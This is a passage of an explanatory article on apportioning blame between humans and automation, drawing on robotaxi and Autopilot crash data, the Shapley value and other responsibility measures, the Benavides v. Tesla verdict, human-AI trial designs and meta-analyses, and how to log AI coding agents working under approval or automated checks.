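In the equation for the pair rate, these crashes belong in h, the harm that the human adds. But Tesla reported all five to NHTSA with its system "verified engaged", according to Motorhead, and in two of them the remote operator's driving is mentioned only in the written account. An analyst who used only the coded fields would attribute those two to the software. Three of the five happened after Tesla began removing the monitors. If all three are among the 24 driverless crashes, excluding them lowers the rate from about 12 per million miles to 10.5.

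That adjustment resolves uncertainty in the software's favor. In four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or could not continue when the remote operator took over. Without the operator, it would have stayed where it was, which might be harmless in an alley but dangerous in a traffic lane.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This has to be true, because a takeover that goes well does not produce a crash report. Judging the remote operators would require knowing the total number of takeovers. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be alarming, while five in 50,000 might be acceptable, since takeovers help move stranded cars out of the way.

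Waymo also has remote staff who can help when a car runs into trouble. Reimer told Fortune that the driving is highly automated but not autonomous, because people still play a large part behind the scenes. In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, Motorhead found none with a remote driver at the time of the crash. Remote driving is therefore unlikely to explain much of Waymo's crash record, but remote advice could still affect it. Good advice about a blocked road may prevent a crash, which then never appears in the data, and bad advice may lead to one that is attributed to the software in the report.

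Waymo's driverless crash rate therefore still reflects the work of both humans and the machine, although the remote staff contribute much less than a supervisor who watches every mile. It is the right rate for predicting how the service will perform with its present remote staff. If a company wanted to give each remote worker ten times as many cars, it would need to know how often the workers' answers had prevented a crash. To find out, it would have to replay the remote requests as Waymo replayed its test drivers' interventions.

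## Dividing responsibility for a single accident

Replaying a fleet's interventions gives an estimate of how many crashes its supervisors prevent. After a single crash, a court or an investigator has to work out what would have happened if the software or the person had acted differently, and sometimes who should pay.

A cause, in the simplest sense, is something without which the accident would not have happened. Fault is a failure to do what one should have done. If a speeding car hits a legally parked van, the van's position is a cause, because the car would have missed it if the van had been parked elsewhere, but the van's owner is not at fault. Both differ from a contribution to the accident rate, which is the number of accidents per million miles that would be avoided if, for example, the software stopped making errors. Software errors could cause half of a fleet's crashes without contributing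 to the particular crash a court is considering.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Under the usual "but for" test, the software's error is a cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. The test works well for one failure at a time. When a crash needed two failures, both pass the test, so each seems to account for the whole crash.

The same thing happens with rates. Suppose an analyst knows how many accidents a fleet would have with and without machine errors, and with and without human lapses.

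| Machine errors? | Human lapses? | Accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 |

With both machine errors and human lapses, the real fleet has 9 accidents per million miles. Removing the machine errors would prevent 7 of these, leaving 2. Removing the human lapses would prevent 8, leaving 1. The two reductions add up to 15, or 167% of the original 9 accidents.

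The simplest explanation is that 1 of the 9 accidents needed only the machine error, 2 needed only the lapse, and the other 6 needed both. Fixing either problem would prevent those 6, so adding the two reductions counts them twice. Both reductions are still correct on their own, and a company deciding which problem to fix first should use them, but fixing both problems would prevent 9 accidents, not 15.

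The but-for test can also leave no one responsible. Suppose a car crashes when its brakes have failed and its driver isn't looking at the road. Working brakes alone would not have prevented the crash, because the driver didn't press the pedal, and neither would an attentive driver alone, because the pedal did nothing. Neither failure passes the test, although correcting both would have prevented the crash.

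*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier model that deals with this case. It gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made a difference. For the car with no brakes, N is 1 for each failure, so each party gets 50%. But when a crash needed both failures, N is 0 and each party gets 100%, so the total is again 200%.

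### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a game theory method from 1953, gives each failure a share, and the shares always add up to exactly the total. A failure's share is the amount by which removing it reduces the total, averaged over every possible order of removing the failures one by one.

| Order of removal | Saved by removing machine errors | Saved by removing human lapses |
|---|---|---|
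| Machine errors first | 7 | 2 |
| Human lapses first | 1 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |

With two parties, the method assigns each one the accidents it causes alone plus half of those that need both. The machine's share is therefore 1 + 3 = 4 accidents per million miles and the human's is 2 + 3 = 5, for a total of 9.

The data don't require an equal split of the 6 joint accidents. Dividing them in proportion to the accidents each party causes alone would assign 3 of the 9 total accidents to the machine and 6 to the human. Someone who thinks that catching machine errors is the supervisor's whole job might assign all 6 joint accidents to her, for totals of 1 for the machine and 8 for the human. Someone who thinks the manufacturer should have expected lapses might assign all 6 to the machine, for totals of 7 and 2. All these splits fit the same table and give the same predictions of how many accidents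 any repair would prevent, so choosing between them is a question of fairness that further crash data could not settle.

The argument for the Shapley value is that it follows from some appealing principles. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) restate a known proof that only the Shapley value distributes the whole loss, assigns equal blame to equal contributors, and makes each party's blame depend only on what that party adds to the loss, without lowering the blame when that contribution grows.

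They also prove that if a method distributes the whole loss, treats equal contributors equally and gives no blame to a party that contributes nothing, it must sometimes blame a party more for behaving in a way that improves the joint result. The Shapley value has this flaw. In one of their simulations, two agents steered the same figure across a grid, and the second could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent acted best when it had an accurate model of its partner's mistakes, but that was not when the Shapley value gave it the least blame. A company that used the Shapley value to set supervisors' bonuses could penalize someone for learning when to intervene.

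The researchers propose an alternative that avoids some of this problem by leaving part of the loss unassigned. That might suit a company reviewing its own operations, but it is less useful to a court that has to decide who pays a victim's medical bills.

The Shapley value also can't recover the machine's own error rate. In Systems A and B from the first section, every crash needed both a machine error and a human miss. The Shapley value therefore splits the blame equally between human and machine in both systems, although System A's software made ten times as many dangerous errors as System B's.

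### Measuring how much the person decided

Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose a measure of the person's influence on what the pair does. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If Z is the action finally taken, the human share is

human share = H(Z given everything the machine observed and recommended) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows what the machine did, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once this is known. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the person's choices are independent of the machine's output, the share is 1.

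Suppose software flags half of a bank's transactions as suspicious. An employee blocks 90% of the flagged ones and 10% of the others, so she blocks half overall, and the entropy of her decision, H(Z), is 1 bit. Once we know whether the software flagged a transaction, the remaining uncertainty about her decision is about 0.47 bits, so her share of the responsibility is 47%.

To calculate the share, an analyst needs to know how often each combination of machine output and human action occurs. The method assumes that these frequencies are stable, which is a problem if people become less attentive as they get used to a machine. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system whose operator makes the final decision. They also assumed that the operator is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets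 from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. They conclude that requiring a "human in the loop" can be misleading, because the human may have very little influence on the result. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the model with participants' behavior in a laboratory and found that it helped predict both the participants' actual influence and how responsible they felt.

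However, influence on the action is different from influence on harm. The bank employee would have the same 47% share if she departed from the software's advice at random. A driver who lets the car drive for thousands of miles, then grabs the wheel once and prevents a death, would have a share close to zero.

The measure also needs many repetitions, so it can't be applied to a single event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, begin with a 2011 case in which the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorized trading after failing to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. To judge whether someone should have followed a warning, Douer and Meyer propose two further measures, one of how much of the relevant information came from the person and one of how reasonable the person's choice was.

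In their example, one case in five is a real problem. An alarm goes off, and based on the alarm alone, the probability of a problem is 72%. Based on the person's own observation alone, it is 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real.

The first measure compares the combined estimate with the two separate ones. Because 8% is much closer to 1% than to 72%, the person supplied most of the information, with a share of 79%. The second measure uses the value of each outcome, which is 10 for a correct decision, −10 for acting on a false alarm and −20 for missing a real problem:

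acting on the alarm: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

ignoring it: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

Ignoring the alarm was the better choice, so it scores 100% for reasonableness. The person was not at fault, even though they had most of the influence on a decision that ended badly.

The reasonableness score is less informative for choices that were not the best. It equals e raised to the chosen action's expected value minus the best action's. Acting on the alarm therefore scores e^−16, or practically zero. If the analyst divided all the values by ten, the score would be e^−1.6, or 20%, although the situation and the ranking of the choices would be the same. A court could use the method to check whether a driver made the best available choice, but a score of 20% would have little meaning unless everyone had agreed on the scale beforehand.

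### Changing one decision and replaying the rest

Many accidents follow a series of decisions, each affecting the next. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues change one decision in a recorded sequence, estimate how the result would have changed, and trace how that effect would have come about.

The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one run, the treatment fails. The method estimates that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

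A but-for test would assign responsibility to the clinician on this basis alone, but part of the 82% depends on what the clinician and the AI would have done after the override. The method attributes 54.4% of the effect to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to the two parties' later decisions. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between them, because the separate effects of the clinician and the AI do not add up to their joint effect. In a test on thousands of alternative decisions, the discrepancy was as large as 95%.

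The researchers suggest that the clinician might reasonably be expected to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI would respond later. On that view, she would bear 73.5% of the blame for her decision instead of all of it. The remaining 26.5% is the part of the effect that would have come through the AI's later recommendations. The calculation can't determine what a clinician should be expected to foresee.

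The method requires a record of every state and action, and a model of how the patient responds to treatment and how each party makes decisions. Even that is not enough, because several models can fit the same data but disagree about what would have happened. Suppose two treatments each save half of all patients, and a patient who received the first has died. These survival rates are consistent with both treatments saving the same half, in which case the second would not have helped her, or with their saving opposite halves, in which case it would certainly have saved her.

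Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that the hidden chance factors are independent of one another and affect outcomes in a regular, ordered way. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest calculating a range instead. In a simulator, researchers can at least check how much the result depends on them. After a real crash, an opposing expert could choose different assumptions and get a different percentage.

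### A jury's division of fault

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Insurance Journal reported that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

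The Chinese news article *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a pedestrian's death. The jury ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB describes the verdict, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

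The 33% is the share of responsibility the jury assigned to Tesla, not the probability that Tesla caused the harm. Douer and Meyer explain that a claimant in an ordinary civil case has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A court that is 51% sure treats the cause as certain. The court then divides the damages between the parties under the doctrine of comparative responsibility. The jury therefore accepted that Tesla was a cause of the harm before setting its share. If Tesla's $43 million is that third, the compensatory damages totaled about $130 million.

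Data from the car did not settle the matter. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The dispute over the mode flag in the Katy crash was of the same kind. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the impact, which their side eventually recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Even a complete log would have shown only what the car and the driver did, and the jury would still have had to decide what each should have done.

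Much of the argument was about why McGee had stopped watching. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash case*. Tesla's side replied that the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, later revealed to have been staged, which said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". If such marketing makes drivers less attentive, the company contributes to the human lapse as well as to the machine error, and a table that treats the two as separate failures omits this link.

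In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. Its coalition opposes any duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

Punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, and a party with a minor share of the responsibility can have behaved very badly. The jury's finding that the driver was primarily responsible therefore doesn't rule out punishing Tesla, although Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that it does. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant.

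The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The division of fault could greatly affect that limit. If the court counts only Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be $129 million, and the punitive award would fall by $71 million. If it counts the full $130 million, the limit would be $390 million, well above the punitive award.

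Legislators can also change how much a manufacturer has to pay for the same conduct. Electrek reports that a Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Several causes and no percentages

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) instead describes how several protections failed in the last few seconds before an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

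The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable collision and relied on the operator to step in. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

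The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The board did not assign a percentage to any of these factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If changing the software, the disabled brakes or the pedestrian's behavior would also have done so, and each factor were therefore assigned full responsibility, the shares would add up to several hundred percent. The NTSB doesn't need to divide responsibility into shares, because its purpose is to prevent further accidents. It does not assign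 fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The board sent its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and an association of motor vehicle administrators. Although it identified the operator's failure as the probable cause, it evidently thought organizations were better placed to prevent the next crash. Still, calling one failure the "probable cause" and the rest "contributing" ranks them, and readers could easily mistake that ranking for a division of blame.

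### The person who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had limited control over. The title compares the human operator, who absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline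 blaming it primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to judging those actions separately from the design and management of the plant.

For cars, one could reply that drivers accept a duty to supervise, since a person who switches on partial automation is still the driver and can see the road and reach the brake. This reply has some force in both crashes described above. McGee and the Uber operator could have seen the danger by looking up, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were looking at misleading instruments. Elish's idea of a person with limited control therefore fits the plant operators better than it fits McGee or the Uber operator.

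A person with a duty to supervise a machine may still do it poorly, because attention tends to fade when the machine rarely needs correcting. The NTSB called the Uber operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". A company that can foresee such lapses, and removes the emergency braking that might have made up for them, has failed in a duty of its own, even if the driver is also at fault.

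The Florida verdict shows that the human does not always absorb all the blame. The jury held McGee mainly responsible, but it also made Tesla pay for its share and imposed punitive damages on the company alone. Judging whether an operator has become a moral crumple zone requires knowing what that person could see, how much time they had, and whether the system's designers had good reason to expect them to be watching.

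## Trials of the person, the machine and the pair

Nobody can rerun a crash with a more attentive driver, so any division of blame for it depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. For a large group of people or cases, a randomized trial can replace some of those assumptions with measurements. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the machine, then compare the results.

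### What random assignment adds

In the invented freeway example, Autopilot appeared 40% safer than manual driving only because drivers took over for the difficult stretches. Suppose a coin toss before each trip decided whether the driver used the automation. Difficult miles, tired drivers, bad weather and any unrecorded factors would then be about equally common in both groups. With enough trips, the two crash rates would be the same.

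This works only if researchers count each crash under the mode assigned by the coin toss, even if the driver had since switched modes. A driver assigned to automation will still switch it off for roadworks, and counting a crash there as manual would bring back the old bias. Counting by assignment does dilute the measured difference between the modes, as in the fleet comparisons.

An insurer could run a trial without telling anyone when to use the software. Suppose it offers a discount on engaged miles to a random half of its existing customers. Those customers engage the software for 60% of their miles and have 9.6 claims per million miles. The others engage it for 40% and have 10. The discount moved 20% of miles to the software and prevented 0.4 claims, so the benefit is

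0.4 / 0.20 = 2 fewer claims per million miles moved

This estimate covers only the miles that customers moved because of the discount, but those are the miles that matter when an insurer sets a discount. The estimate would be wrong if the discount changed claims in another way, such as by leading people to drive more at night.

Even a perfect trial of this kind compares the pair with the person. It can't show how the software would do on its own.

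### Three arms

An arm is a group in a trial whose members all get the same treatment. The full design for a shared task has three arms: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pair and person alone | Does giving people the machine help? |
| Pair and machine alone | Does keeping the person help? |
| Machine alone and person alone | Which should do the task if only one can? |
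| Pair and the better of the two alone | Is it worth combining them? |

Suppose a doctor reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, the software reads 90 correctly, and the doctor using the software reads 80 correctly. A study without a machine-alone arm would correctly show that the software helped the doctor, but not that the doctor made the software's results worse. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital can't use the software alone, so the doctor alone is the practical baseline and the pair is the best option available.

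The machine-alone arm also measures e, the machine error rate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of them.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
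| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone made 27 errors per 100 cases in both tasks. The pair made 31 per 100 on the hotel reviews. At most 27 of these could be AI errors that people failed to correct, so people must have turned at least 4 correct answers into wrong ones. This means h is at least 4 per 100 in the equation R = e × m + h. The pair made only 10 errors per 100 on the birds. Even if people added no errors of their own, they missed at most 10 of the AI's 27, so the miss rate m was at most 37%.

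Researchers can do better than these bounds if they record the AI's suggestion and the person's final answer for every case. They can then count the AI errors that people failed to correct and the errors they introduced.

A machine-alone arm is easy to run when the cases are photographs or written reviews, because the software can process the same set. It is much harder to run for driving, where each turn of the wheel changes what happens next and an uncorrected error can kill someone.

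### Experiments that had all three

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the pair. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons on very different scales, so they converted them to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for the number of participants.

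The pairs did better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
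| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Part of the overall loss may come from the method, because the better of two measured averages tends to be one that was raised by chance. If a person and an AI are equally good, and each average is about as uncertain as one from 50 participants, the higher average will overstate the true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That could explain some of the −0.23, but very little of the −0.54.

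In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is plausible and fits the results for hotel reviews and birds. But the experimenters randomly assigned people to arms without randomizing the difficulty of the task, and the two tasks differ in more than whether the person or the AI was better. For example, someone can check a suggested species against the photograph, while a fake review may contain nothing to check. A better test would vary the AI's accuracy at random within a single task.

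Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. As of October 26, 2026, the new review covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. As before, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

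Fewer than 9% of the new comparisons, 171 in all, included a measurement of the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can tell whether the person improved on what the AI would have done alone. The experiments that did measure the AI alone may also be unusual, so the average of −0.35 is less reliable than the average of 0.53.

In the update, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 review. Both findings again come from comparing experiments that differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues present them as ideas to test. They checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, which would catch gross errors but not rare ones.

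The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its results probably describe models that people no longer use. If current models are stronger on the same tasks, the AI alone would now outperform the person alone in more of the comparisons. Pairs did worst in such comparisons in 2024.

This loss is not inevitable. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and machines made different mistakes. Adding even one AI model to a group of people helped. A group can weigh several diagnoses, whereas one person deciding whether to accept a suggestion may discard a correct one. People may therefore lower a machine's score because of how they use its advice, even when they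 have knowledge it lacks.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial compared standard mammography screening with AI-supported screening, but had no machine-alone arm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI sorted the mammograms, sending some to one radiologist and some to two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

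Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so screening with AI found more cancers without recalling a larger share of healthy women. The difference was larger among women with extremely dense breasts, for whom screening with AI found 71.1% of cancers and the standard method found 60%.

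The trial assigned each woman's method at random, so the method is the likely explanation for the difference. The AI-supported method combined the AI's help with detection, its sorting of the mammograms and a smaller number of human readings, and the trial does not show what each contributed. It also does not show how the AI would have done alone, because the radiologists may have caught many of its errors or dismissed cancers that it had found. A health service can use the trial to decide whether to replace some second readings with AI, but not whether to do without radiologists.

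Running the software over the stored images could partly fill the gap. This is simpler than replaying a driver's takeover, because a mammogram stays the same whoever reads it. However, if only the software would have recalled a woman, she never had a biopsy, so researchers would learn of any cancer only if it was found later.

The detection rates also need careful interpretation because they count interval cancers as missed. These are cancers that doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years after the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Together with the detection rates, these numbers imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without.

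AI-supported screening found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier can help, but the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't measure how many women benefited.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but it gave no results for the two working together. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians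 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The participant, either a physician or an AI, starts with a case summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only what the participant asks for. If the participant orders a test that the patient's actual doctors never ran, the model invents a plausible result. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

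This arrangement gives the physicians and MAI-DxO the same access to the case, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the physicians worked individually, whereas a hospital would call in specialists for a baffling case. No physician worked with the system, so the study cannot show whether a hospital should give its doctors MAI-DxO, let it work alone or do neither.

The two scores don't determine what a pair would achieve. In 100 difficult cases, the system would get 83 right and 17 wrong. A doctor who corrected half of those errors would improve on the system only if she changed no more than 8 of its correct answers to wrong ones. If she would be right in only 36 cases by herself, she would be wrong in at least 47 that the system gets right, and she would have to accept its answer in at least 39 of them. A doctor who couldn't tell when to overrule the system would probably do better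 to accept its answer every time.

In Microsoft's next study, patients at a Boston hospital will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Using real patients instead of simulated cases would be a large improvement, but EconoTimes describes no arm in which physicians use the system, so this study won't show how physicians perform with it either.

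### Behavior in a trial

People in a trial usually know that someone is scoring them. A doctor who expects researchers to check each answer may examine the AI's suggestion more carefully than she would at the end of a long shift, and her miss rate will then be lower in the trial than in practice.

Instructions and the choice of cases can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested a language model alone, 42 physicians alone, and the same physicians with the model's suggestions, all on the same 40 cases. The researchers told the physicians that the suggestions might be wrong and should be assessed critically, a reminder that few people get with every case at work.

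Every case also involved a rare disease. A model that suggests rare diseases too readily would do well on such a test. The test included no patients with ordinary back pain, so the model had no chance to lead physicians to misdiagnose them. In the notation used for cars, the test leaves out much of h. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer, so the readers faced the long runs of normal images that make screening tedious.

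The order of the rounds also mixes the effect of the model's help with any effect of a second look. Each physician first diagnosed all 40 cases unaided, then diagnosed them again with the model's help on the same day. Asking a random half of the physicians to reconsider their answers without the model would have separated the two effects.

Short trials can't capture habits that form over months, such as the over-trust that some drivers develop. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their averages don't support firm conclusions about long-term effects on learning or skill. To measure these effects, researchers would have to give the AI to only one of two groups for a year or more, then test both groups without it.

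But the software tested in a long trial may have been replaced by the time the results are published. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first women in April 2021 and published the interval cancer results in January 2026. They could not have finished much sooner, because interval cancers can take two years to appear.

### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial of 106,000 women was too small to show whether AI reduces interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but there were only 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third lower to almost a fifth higher. The researchers could conclude only that AI-supported reading was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they had set in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction, a trial would need about 1.2 million women.

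A driving trial would have to be even larger. To detect a 10% reduction in major highway collisions, it would need about 7 billion miles in each arm. That is roughly twice the earlier figure, which assumed unlimited manual driving for comparison. If everyone drove 10,000 highway miles a year and followed instructions perfectly, the trial would need 1.4 million drivers for a year.

Driving logs already cover billions of miles. They include drivers behaving as they normally do, the latest software, and roads no researcher would have thought to test. They are the only realistic source of evidence about a fault that causes one death in a billion miles. A trial gives a comparison without confounding, and if it includes a machine-alone arm, it can measure how often the machine errs. But it can do this only for harms common enough to occur during the trial.

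Researchers can also use a small trial to find out how far to trust a large log. In the Super Cruise study by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, cars braked hard 37% less often with the system on, but the drivers had chosen when to use it. A trial could assign Super Cruise at random for each trip, and hard braking is common enough that a modest number of cars would be enough. The researchers would then analyze the same trips again as if they were an ordinary log, comparing periods with the system on and off and ignoring the random assignment. If this second analysis showed a 37% reduction and the randomized one showed 20%, drivers' choices would account for the other 17 percentage points.

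Analysts could use the size of that bias as a rough correction when they compare crash rates in the full log. This assumes that drivers' choices distort crash rates about as much as hard-braking rates, which may not be true. For example, a driver who takes over because the car ahead is behaving erratically might prevent a crash by braking hard.

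## Measuring AI agents that work under human review

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, changing files or sending messages. Its users may approve its actions, edit its work or interrupt it. Whatever goes wrong ends up in a joint record. The equation R = e × m + h still applies, where e is the number of serious errors the agent makes, m is the share that the reviewer lets through, and h includes harm the reviewer causes, such as an edit that breaks working code.

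In some ways agents are easier to study than cars. Software can log everything an agent does, and researchers can rerun a task on a copy of the same files without endangering anyone. But agents have no good unit of work comparable to the mile driven, and an error in their work, unlike a serious crash, can go unnoticed for months.

### Who approved what

An agent can work in three modes. In suggestion mode, it proposes a change and the person decides whether to make it. In approval mode, it does the work itself but asks permission before each action. In unattended mode, it acts without asking, and the person looks at the result later, if at all.

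*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that programmers have to check both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way, whose effects may never appear in the code. An agent could fix a bug correctly but delete a customer database in the process. A log therefore needs to record how each action was authorized and, separately, whether anyone reviewed the finished work.

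One label for a whole session would be too coarse to show which actions a person approved. According to Anthropic's 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions with the coding agent start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost any program to run. A session in approval mode can therefore include many actions that nobody approved individually.

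In auto mode, which became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Since this program supervises the agent in place of a human, an analyst should record these actions separately from fully unattended ones.

The analyst also needs a rule for assigning harm to a mode. A look-back window of five or 30 seconds is too short when faulty code can run for months before it fails. A better rule is to trace the harm to the action or line of code that caused it, and assign it to the mode in use when the action was taken or the line was written.

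### Nothing as good as a mile

A mile is the same length whoever is driving, and a better driver doesn't need fewer miles to reach the same place. No common unit of agent activity has both properties.

| Unit | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Action, such as one command | A better agent may need fewer actions for the same task |
| Turn, the agent's work between two human messages | Some turns last seconds and others most of an hour |
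| Hour of work | A faster agent does more in an hour, and several can work at once |
| Pull request, a proposed set of code changes | Developers can split or combine them |
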